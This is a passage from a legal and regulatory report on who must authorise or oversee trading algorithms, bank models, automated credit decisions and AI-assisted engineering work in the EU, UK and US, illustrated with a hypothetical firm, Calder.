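Retraining is therefore on the list, but ESMA calls it good practice to consider a retest, which is weaker than saying that every retraining is a material change. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations, each harmless, can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that compares each version only with the previous one will miss the cumulative change.

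Under Article 11 of RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it, in proportion to the size of the change. Moving an unchanged algorithm to a new server could therefore require a review without requiring a new authorisation of the algorithm.

The briefing is non-binding, and national regulators do not have to adopt it or explain why they haven't. They may still use it in inspections, as ESMA encourages them to. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, another law firm's commentary, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. A firm can reasonably depart from ESMA's definition, but it should write down its own before an inspector asks for it.

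### Human clicks, AI signals and bought-in algorithms

ESMA considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading, and therefore subject to RTS 6, when software determines the price, size or timing of an order, even if a trader approves every order. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.

The authorisation requirement in Article 5(2) is slightly narrower, because it covers only algorithms that lead to order execution. The Commission's recitals exempt an algorithm from testing if people execute all its orders by non-automated means. If Calder's program recommends buying 20 lots at a certain price and a trader phones a broker to place the order, the subsidiary may not need authorisation for the program, though ESMA might still call the activity algorithmic trading. If the trader instead presses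 a button that sends the program's order to the exchange, the subsidiary should get authorisation.

Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, specifically addresses AI, but ESMA applies the existing duties to it. Firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. ESMA also concludes that algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must have a general understanding of how they work. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. ESMA doesn't say how much explanation is enough, so a firm using a neural network has to decide what its compliance officer needs to know. The officer probably doesn't need to understand each parameter, but should know which inputs affect the orders most and what the program does when one of them is missing.

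ESMA also describes firms using an AI system to generate trading signals and a conventional algorithm, which they may have tested years ago, to turn those signals into orders. ESMA wants the limits on orders to reflect the full range of signals the AI system could produce, including signals unlike any the algorithm has received before. A person who authorises only the conventional algorithm overlooks the AI system, which is the source of the risk.

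The EU's AI Act adds little to these requirements for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not list AI-based trading as a high-risk use, but that the list is reviewed every year.

An investment firm that buys an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA expects the firm's contract with the vendor to give it access to test records and the power to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. A designated person who can't see the vendor's tests has no sound basis for authorising the algorithm. When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA makes the executing firm responsible, but CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant it to apply only to outsourced trading.

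### Britain: a certified approver and an accountable senior manager

The copy of the European Commission's regulation on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) website still includes Article 5(2), in a chapter last updated in October 2025.

Under FCA rules, approving the deployment of a trading algorithm, or of a material amendment to one, is also a *certification function*, a job whose holder could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm, not the FCA, must check that the holder is fit and proper, give her a certificate and repeat the assessment every year. Someone checking an authorisation in London should therefore ask for both the authorisation and the certificate that was valid on the day she gave it. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification regime from statute and letting regulators replace it with their own rules, so firms should check the current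 FCA Handbook.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also expects each bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for its framework for managing model risk. This expectation is in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and covers banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The manager has to make sure that the firm has policies, clear roles, independent validation and enough staff, and that somebody acts on the validators' findings. The manager does not sign off each model.

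SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, but the regulator can act against the senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Calder's London subsidiary is not a bank and has no such permission, so it needs a certified approver, but SS1/23 does not require it to have a senior manager for model risk.

The best recent evidence of how well firms follow these rules is an FCA review dated 21 August 2025 (Charles Russell Speechlys, *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*). It covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money (Lewis, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*). According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, some had no formal documented procedure for deploying algorithms, and it was unclear who owned key parts of the process. Some also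 kept poor records of conformance tests. Ten firms are too few to show how common these faults are, but algorithmic trading is these firms' main business, and RTS 6 had applied for more than seven years. The FCA made no new rules, but asked firms to attest that they had fixed the problems.

### The United States: certified controls and registered developers

American securities rules have no direct counterpart to Article 5(2). SEC Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or let customers use theirs. These brokers must have controls that block orders above set credit limits and orders that look like mistakes. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify every year that the controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed their effectiveness.

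The certificate covers only the controls around an algorithm. A chief executive could sign an accurate certificate in March, and the firm could launch a faulty program in April without anyone's signature. The rule relies on the controls to catch the program's bad orders, but they don't always do so. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after its controls failed to stop bad orders.

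FINRA's Rule 1220 requires anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares, preferred stock or convertible debt to register as a *securities trader* and pass the Series 57 examination. The same requirement applies to anyone who supervises that work from day to day. The rule is meant to ensure that the lead developer has some knowledge of trading rules, since a good programmer may not know that a pattern of orders is manipulative. It does not require the developer to certify the code or anyone else to authorise its release.

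An American broker may well have an internal release procedure, and it should, because its general duty to supervise its business covers algorithms. Neither rule specifies who gives the authorisation, so anyone looking for it will have to start with the firm's own procedures.

Neither rule applies to a program that trades gas futures on a US exchange, because both concern securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, proposed registration and testing requirements for algorithmic traders in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

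### Energy trading under REMIT

REMIT is the EU's law against market abuse in wholesale electricity and gas. A 2024 revision added Article 5a, which applies to any market participant that trades by algorithm, including utilities that have never traded financial instruments. The article, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (2024), requires participants to have effective systems and risk controls, trading limits, and arrangements for system failures. Their systems must be "fully tested and properly monitored". Participants must also notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, that they trade by algorithm.

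Article 5a does not require a named approver. A utility with adequate controls and tests could comply without one, but it would struggle to prove that it had complied. According to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), the national regulator may ask for a description of the trading strategies, the trading parameters and the controls, and participants must keep these records for five years. A utility that has a designated person authorise each algorithm, as RTS 6 would require, will have most of these records in one file.

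Many participants may not have taken even the first step. Only 671 of the 21,169 participants registered in ACER's database, about 3%, had declared that they trade by algorithm. Yet automated systems accounted for 70% of the volume on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. A few large traders could produce most of that volume, so these figures don't prove that thousands of companies are breaking the rule. Still, ACER regards the number of declarations as low. One likely reason is that companies don't realise that bought software counts. ACER counts stand-alone programs from vendors, however simple, and exchange functions that manage an order automatically.

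From 29 October 2027, reports of standard electricity and gas trades will include a code identifying the algorithm that placed the order. This will make it harder to use an algorithm without declaring it.

An approver in this market should ask what a trading strategy is for as well as whether the software works, as three Spanish cases show. In 2024 Spain's regulator sanctioned three energy companies whose bots had sent large numbers of orders to the power exchange. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and were meant to slow the exchange's system, so that the companies' real orders would be first in the queue when capacity on the link with France opened up. The decisions were open to appeal. If the allegations are right, the bots worked as their owners intended and would have passed a test for malfunctions.

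RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade financial instruments, such as gas futures, while a utility selling electricity for delivery in the next hour usually has only REMIT to consider. Article 5a is not law in Great Britain, which left the EU before the revision.

### Bank models under the US guidance

The Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, replaced a letter from 2011. It mentions the time "before and after a model is approved for use" but does not specify who approves it. It recommends clear roles and says that sound governance identifies the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model. Each American bank has to decide who gives final approval, and its policy may name a committee, a business head or the chief risk officer.

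SR 26-2 is more specific about the people who challenge a model. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. By contrast, RTS 6 requires an identifiable person to authorise an algorithm but specifies little about what that person must know. A bank or trading firm that wanted approval to be a useful check would name the person who authorises and make sure that person meets the SR 26-2 criteria.

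How much scrutiny a model gets should depend on its *materiality*, which combines its purpose with the amount of business that relies on it. A model that helps to value a $5 billion loan book should get more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for cash machines. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only list the model, monitor its performance and watch for a change in its use. Because this classification can determine how closely anyone examines the model, the bank should not leave it to the team that wants the model approved.

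A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validating it should tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations. Whoever approves the early use should set an end date for it. The guidance doesn't call for one, but without it a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

None of this is enforceable in itself, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so models that do the same job can be treated differently. Suppose one bank predicts loan defaults with a neural network trained on repayment records, and another asks a large language model to read each borrower's file and estimate the risk. Both produce a probability of default, but only the neural network falls within SR 26-2. The language model would probably be harder to validate, yet the bank has to design the controls itself.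 OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which issued the same guidance, said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems, but that is an early step and would not provide the missing guidance.

### Human judgement in EU credit-risk models

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires European banks to maintain human oversight of their own credit-risk models for as long as they use them. These models sort borrowers into grades that help to determine how much capital a bank must hold. Under Article 174, the bank must complement such a model with human judgement and oversight to review the grades it assigns and make sure that staff use it appropriately. The people involved must take account of all relevant information that the model did not consider, and the bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results.

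For example, a model may give a maker of car parts a good grade based on last year's accounts, but the credit officer has learned that the company's largest customer cancelled its contract on Monday. Under Article 174, the bank must consider that information when grading the company. Under Article 172, the bank must also document when staff may override the model and who is responsible for approving the override.

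Article 189 separately requires the bank's board, or one of its committees, and senior management to approve all material aspects of the rating process. European law therefore provides for human involvement both when the bank adopts the process and when it grades borrowers. SR 26-2 mentions expert judgement and adjustments to a model's output, but does not require anyone to review individual results.

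Article 174 doesn't require a person to review every grade, and a bank with two million mortgages could not do so. It also doesn't specify how many grades are enough. A bank that reviews only the cases its model flags as doubtful may miss errors the model made with high confidence, so it should also review a random sample.

### A trading model retrained every week

Suppose Calder's London subsidiary has now deployed its program, which uses a machine-learning model to predict gas prices. Every Saturday night, software retrains the model on the latest data. Does the designated person have to authorise the program again each Monday?

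RTS 6 does not directly specify which retrainings need authorisation. ESMA's briefing does not apply in Britain, but Macfarlanes and CMS suggest that British firms may find it helpful because the underlying rules are similar. On the widest reading of ESMA's definition, every retraining needs authorisation, because any retraining may alter the program's behaviour. Calder could adopt that policy, and in principle no supervisor would object. But it would require 52 authorisations a year, most of them for trivial changes, and by spring the designated person might be signing them without reading them.

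A better policy is to retest every week and authorise again only when the change is substantial. When the designated person first authorises the program, she also authorises the retraining procedure, which fixes the inputs, the type of model, the tests and how much change she will accept without seeing it. The subsidiary then runs each retrained version through the same 20 past trading days, including some of the most turbulent, and compares the results with those of the version she last authorised.

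In this example, the authorised version built a position of at most 400 contracts on those days, and Calder's tolerance is 10%. Retraining adds about eight contracts in each of the first six weeks.

| Week | What changed | Largest position in the test | Fresh authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | New data only | Rises from 408 to 440 | No, because the result is within 10% of 400 |
| 6 | New data only | 448 | Yes, because small changes have added up to 12% |
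| 9 | Analysts add a weather forecast as an input | 450 | Yes, because the program's logic and data sources have changed |
| 12 | The retrained program also starts to trade electricity futures | No earlier result to compare | Yes, because the program has entered a new market |
| 15 | Analysts raise the maximum order size along with the retraining | 452 | Yes, because a risk limit has changed |

Comparing each result only with the previous week's would not have raised an alarm in week six, because no single retraining changed the result by more than about 2%. Once the designated person authorises the new version, 448 becomes the figure for later comparisons. In week nine the test result barely moved, but the program now depends on a weather forecast, and a test on 20 past days may not show what happens when the forecast is badly wrong.

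The 10% tolerance is invented, and neither RTS 6 nor ESMA provides for one. A real firm would use several measures, such as losses, the number of cancelled orders and the program's behaviour when prices jump, since a model can change dangerously without taking a larger position. Requiring a fresh authorisation every three months, whatever the tests show, would also be sensible. A supervisor could still treat every retraining as a substantial update, so Calder should record its reasons for the policy before relying on it.

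Under Article 5(7) of RTS 6, the firm's records must at least show what each material change to the software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. When software retrains itself, no person makes the change directly, so Calder should enter the name of the employee responsible for the retraining procedure rather than "system".

For week six, the record should identify the exact version of the model and its training data. It should also contain the test results for the new version and the last authorised one, the limits in force, and the designated person's decision, with her name and the time. If she authorised the new version at 9.40 on Monday and it began trading at 11.00, the record shows that approval came first. If it began trading when the market opened at 7.00, it traded without authorisation for nearly three hours, because her approval at 9.40 does not apply retroactively.

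Calder also needs a shorter record for weeks one to five, showing that the tests ran, the result was within the tolerance and the version therefore went live under the existing authorisation. Without this record, an inspector who finds no signature for week four can't tell whether Calder decided that none was necessary or forgot to ask.

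## When the law requires human involvement in automated decisions

The rules on bank models and trading algorithms mainly protect firms and markets. A separate body of law protects the person a model assesses, such as a loan applicant, and much of it depends on whether a human took part in the decision. In Europe, this law covers only individuals, so it doesn't apply to the credit scores Calder calculates for its industrial customers, which are companies, but it does apply to an electricity supplier that scores households before offering them a contract.

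### How a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

As an exception, an organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

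Credit agencies used to argue that they only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

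The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

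The phrase "almost all cases" in the judgment described the facts and did not set a threshold. A bank that refuses 60% of applicants with poor scores, after reading their bank statements, would be a harder case. The judgment also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores. The same score may count as a decision if one bank follows it automatically, but only as evidence if another weighs it against the applicant's income. An agency therefore has good reason to ask lenders how they use its scores.

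The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if no applicant objects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission later tried to change that reading, so lenders should check the current text of Article 22.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or deactivated them over low ratings. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber said it would appeal and that it had ended both practices by 2022.

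### What the applicant can ask to have explained

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a person may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it supplied suggested she was creditworthy.

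The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her with one missed payment in the past year instead of three.

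An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The ruling concerns decisions that are solely automated. A lender that can show real human involvement may therefore owe the applicant less explanation, which gives it a reason to overstate what its staff do. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive partly removes this incentive by giving consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person also took part. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

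A lender that buys its scores should make sure its contract entitles it to the information needed to explain them. Its reviewers need that information too, because they can't judge whether a bad score is wrong without knowing the reasons for it.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

*Meaningful human involvement* is review by someone with the information, competence and authority to change an automated result. The phrase comes from regulators' interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR, which refers only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that token review does not take a decision outside Article 22. They said the reviewer needs this authority and competence, and should consider all the relevant data.

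In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may make regulations specifying which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

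The fullest account of the test is in draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
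- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A lender can use a random sample to check whether its scoring model works well, but refusals outside the sample are still fully automated.

The human review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In the ICO's example, a bank's system sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history. Those decisions are solely automated because a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

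In the ICO's view, some automatic outcomes aren't decisions because the system only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. By the same reasoning, a lender that automatically rejects everyone under 18 has probably made that decision itself, whereas a system that estimates each adult's risk of default is evaluating people.

The guidance doesn't specify how long a review should take or how often a reviewer should disagree with the system. Firms seem to find the test difficult. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that firms implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

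The draft is not final. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, and on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) predicts that the code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

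### Britain now permits what the EU restricts

Until February 2026 Britain had the same Article 22 as the EU. The 2025 Act replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which generally allow solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

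A British lender whose human review turns out to be a formality has therefore not necessarily broken the law, provided it offered the safeguards. A French lender in the same position also needs one of the three exceptions. The British change took effect on 5 February 2026. It is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old rule still governs a refusal from January 2026.

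In these laws, human involvement comes before a decision and can make it a human one, while human intervention comes afterwards, at the request of the person affected. An appeals desk, however good, provides only intervention, so the original refusals are still automated decisions.

### American law requires reasons but no reviewer

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B allow a lender to refuse an application without a human seeing it. The lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just tell her she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender relied on a scoring system alone, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored.

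This resembles the explanation the CJEU requires, although the American lender usually has to act without waiting for a request. Regulation B also covers business borrowers, with lighter notice rules for larger ones, whereas the GDPR doesn't protect companies.

An accurate reason can help an applicant correct a mistake. If the notice cites a default that isn't hers, she can dispute it with the credit agency, but Regulation B doesn't entitle her to have a person at the lender reconsider the application. The American approach relies less on human judgement, but it avoids arguments about whether a reviewer actually considered the case.

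California is moving closer to the European approach. Its privacy regulator has set rules for businesses that use technology to make significant decisions, including lending decisions, without a human who can interpret the output, analyse it and change the result. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. They may not apply to most lenders' scoring, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

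### The EU AI Act requires overseers

The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk. Three of them matter here:

- assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- acting as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water

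Scoring companies and pricing car insurance are not on the list. A *safety component* protects people, property or the infrastructure. A system that detects dangerous pressure in a gas pipeline and closes a valve would probably qualify, but one that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand probably would not, even though the grid operator relies on it.

Article 14 mainly governs design. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

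Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that gives the job to a junior employee who can't suspend the system has not complied.

Neither article requires a person to approve each credit score or insurance price. Article 14 does generally require at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, so the EU did consider approval of individual results and chose not to require it for credit, insurance or energy.

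A bank could therefore comply with the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Suppose a trained overseer monitors a scoring system's error rates and can switch it off, but never opens an individual application. Her oversight may satisfy the AI Act, but the bank would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR because she plays no part in individual refusals.

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the three uses listed above. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, and the delay doesn't affect it.

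### Ten thousand refusals and thirty reversals

Suppose a lender scores its loan applicants, and 10,000 of them fall below the pass mark over 50 working days. The lender says its staff review each case. They reverse 30 refusals, or 0.3%. Was the human involvement meaningful?

In 2019 the ICO said that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers both routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The low reversal rate shows only that the staff routinely agreed with the system, so it is a reason to investigate whether they genuinely assessed its output.

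If the staff reverse only wrong refusals, the reversal rate is the share of refusals that were wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that the staff caught. The same 0.3% reversal rate can therefore occur whether the staff catch most errors or very few. If 35 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong under the lender's own policy, the staff caught 30 of them, or 86%. If 750 were wrong, they caught only 4%.

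To tell these situations apart, the lender could take a random sample of 300 of the 9,970 refusals that stood and give them to experienced underwriters who can't see the score or the first decision. If the underwriters would have accepted 22 of the applicants, about 730 of all 9,970 refusals were probably wrong. If they would have accepted none, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because with a sample of this size the true error rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 100 people.

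The lender could also add 100 test files containing known mistakes, such as a default that belongs to someone else with the same name. Reviewers who catch 85 of them are clearly reading the files, but if they catch only four, most of their approvals are weak evidence that they checked anything. Experiments on automation bias suggest that even conscientious staff will miss some.

These tests measure accuracy, but the human's role in the decision also matters under the law. If the scoring model were perfect, a reviewer who clicked "confirm" without reading would never let a mistake through, but she would not be meaningfully involved. The lender therefore also needs evidence of how the reviews are carried out.

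| Evidence | Suggests real involvement | Suggests a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Staff opened all 10,000 files | Staff opened 600, and the system refused the other 9,400 |
| Timing | Staff made the 30 reversals before any refusal went out | The 30 reversals followed complaints |
| Time available | Four reviewers, with about nine minutes per file | One reviewer, with just over two minutes per file |
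| Information | The application, bank statements and main reasons for the score | The applicant's name and score |
| Authority | A reviewer can reverse a refusal herself | A reversal needs a manager's consent and counts against the reviewer's targets |
| Pattern | Several reviewers made reversals and recorded why | One reviewer made 27 of the 30 |

The share of cases that staff review can be enough to show that some decisions were solely automated. If staff opened only 600 of 10,000 files, the other 9,400 applicants received solely automated refusals. This is true even if staff reversed 30 of the cases they opened, a 5% rate that would suggest careful work. Other evidence, such as review time, needs more interpretation. Two minutes may be enough for an applicant who went bankrupt last month and far too little for a self-employed one with an irregular income.

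A higher reversal rate wouldn't prove that staff were exercising judgement either, since they could look active by reversing 500 refusals at random. Setting a target for reversals would therefore be a mistake.

If the reviews turn out to be a formality, the consequences depend on where the lender operates. In the EU, the lender needs an exception under Article 22 and must provide its safeguards. If it bought the scores from an agency and followed them almost automatically, the agency has probably taken automated decisions too. In Britain, the lender must have offered all 10,000 applicants the safeguards in Article 22C. An American lender must give applicants proper notice, whether or not anyone reviewed the files.

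A British lender that doubts its evidence could treat every refusal as automated and offer the safeguards to everyone. Its staff could then stop confirming 10,000 results and spend longer on the applicants who ask for a review. But some people with good grounds for a reversal will never ask, so the lender should still check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

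## Energy analysis that a named engineer or evaluator must sign

American engineering law is stricter about identifying who is responsible than the rules for lenders, which can show that staff took part in a refusal without naming anyone. A *professional engineer*, or PE, is licensed by a state board, normally after a degree, several years' experience and two examinations. Each PE has a seal, which is a stamp or digital image showing her name and licence number. When she applies it to a document, she accepts personal responsibility for the engineering in it. Her employer can't apply it for her, and she may use it only for work within her competence.

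### What responsible charge requires

She must also have had responsible charge of the work. North Carolina's rule, which the state transport department summarises in NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), requires the engineer to:

- directly control and supervise the work she certifies
- have full professional knowledge of it
- use her authority to review, change, reject or approve it, both in progress and at the end
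- know the project's scope, needs and limitations
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions

A PE doesn't have to do every calculation herself. Junior engineers and software have long done much of the work behind sealed documents. But she has to be involved while the work is going on, so she generally can't seal a stranger's finished study after only reading it, even if she finds no mistakes. The requirement also extends beyond drawings. Under licensing-law wording published by CSI (2024), an institute for construction specification writers, an engineer can be disciplined for sealing reports or calculations prepared outside her responsible charge.

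State law determines which energy documents need a professional engineer's seal, typically ones such as a consultant's substation design or study of high-pressure pipework. Federal rules add others. For example, the owner of a coal-ash pond at a power station must generally have a professional engineer certify the periodic assessment of its embankment's stability. The assessment uses a physical model to calculate the ratio of the forces holding the embankment in place to those pushing it over, which must be at least 1.5 under normal long-term conditions.

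### Oil-spill prevention plans

Oil-spill plans are the clearest case because the regulation sets out what the engineer vouches for. A site that stores more than 1,320 gallons of oil above ground, and could spill it into protected waters, generally needs a Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure (SPCC) plan. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, in EPA's *PE certifying an SPCC plan in a different state*, the plan isn't effective until a PE has reviewed and certified it, unless the site qualifies for an exception. Under 40 CFR 112.3(d), she attests that:

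- she is familiar with the regulation
- she or her agent has visited and examined the site
- the plan follows good engineering practice, including relevant industry standards, and meets the regulation's requirements
- the plan sets procedures for the required inspections and tests
- the plan is adequate for the site

Generative AI could draft such a plan from a site map and a list of tanks, but somebody still has to visit. Suppose Calder keeps backup fuel oil at its Texas power station in a 500,000-gallon tank. A wall around the tank encloses a space 150 feet long, 120 feet wide and 4 feet deep, which holds about 539,000 gallons. An AI-drafted plan might correctly state that the enclosure holds more than the tank. But the regulation also requires room for rain, and the spare 39,000 gallons leaves room for only about three and a half inches. A storm on the Gulf Coast can easily bring more.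 On her visit, the engineer might also find that the wall has cracked.

An engineer who certifies a spill plan does not need a licence in the site's state, because EPA treats the programme as national. But state boards usually require a local licence for engineering work under state law, so an engineer who can certify Calder's spill plan may not be able to seal its boiler study.

EPA's *PE certifying a technical amendment* confirms that a PE must also certify technical amendments. According to J. J. Keller (2024), a compliance publisher, the PE inspects and certifies only the part that changed. If a company uses AI to revise its plan, the system may also reword sections it wasn't asked to change. The engineer should compare the two versions line by line, because otherwise the certification may cover less than the company thinks.

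EPA's *Oil Pollution Prevention* (2006) introduced an option for owners to certify their own plans, without an engineer, if they store 10,000 gallons or less. EHS Daily Advisor's *Special Topics in Environmental Management* adds a condition on past spills: in the previous three years, the site must not have had a single spill of more than 1,000 gallons into protected waters, or two of more than 42 gallons each within twelve months. If the owner wants to replace a standard safeguard with an alternative, a professional engineer may still have to certify that measure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure Plans* (2018), the engineer's certification covers only the alternative measure, not the rest of the plan.

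### Why much internal analysis carries no seal

Many states exempt engineers who work for industrial companies or utilities from the licensing requirement, at least for work on their employer's products and systems. The usual justification is that the company answers for the results and can judge its own staff, whereas a member of the public who hires a consultant can't judge the consultant. California's exemption covers manufacturers, mining companies and public utilities, but not civil engineering. Texas exempts a company's staff when they make reasonable modifications to premises that the public can't enter.

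Calder's boiler study may not need a seal if Calder's own full-time engineers do it as part of a reasonable modification to the plant, because Texas law may not require a licensed engineer for that work. If an outside consultancy does the study, its engineer must seal it, even though the calculation and the danger are the same. The federal rule on spill plans still applies despite a state exemption, but the PE who certifies a plan may be an employee of the company.

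The exemptions came under scrutiny after the 2018 gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, which killed one person. A gas company had replaced an old main without relocating the lines that sensed its pressure, so the company's equipment pumped too much gas into homes. Massachusetts did not require a PE to seal the plans because it exempted utility work. Federal investigators recommended ending the exemption, and the state did so for gas work within months. The investigators later urged about 30 other states to do the same. An engineer with responsible charge might have noticed the problem with the sensing lines, but requiring a seal would not have guaranteed that.

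Exemptions probably leave much of the industry's use of AI outside the boards' authority. A utility's planners could use a neural network to decide which transformers to replace, and in many states no licensed engineer would have to approve the result. A company can still require an engineer's approval in its own procedures, and should when an error could injure someone.

### How licensing boards apply these rules to AI

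The boards that have addressed AI treat it as a tool for which the licensed engineer is responsible. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors did so in its November 2024 *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees*, and concluded that its existing rules were adequate. Engineers may use AI if they review its output, are already competent in the subject, and know how the software stores data, so that clients' information stays confidential.

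North Carolina's board (NCBELS) went further in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, under which the engineer must have complete oversight of the input data and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. She should use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and keep records of inputs, processing methods, validation and her assessments of the AI tool. The document is guidance, but it is based on the board's binding rule on responsible charge.

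The requirement to be able to reproduce the output is the hardest to interpret. It must mean reproducing the engineering results, not the wording of the report, since a language model may word the same report differently each time. An engineer can easily meet this requirement if AI only organises calculations that ordinary software performs. But if a neural network predicts when a transformer will fail, and no established method gives the same answer, she may be unable to meet it, however accurate the network is.

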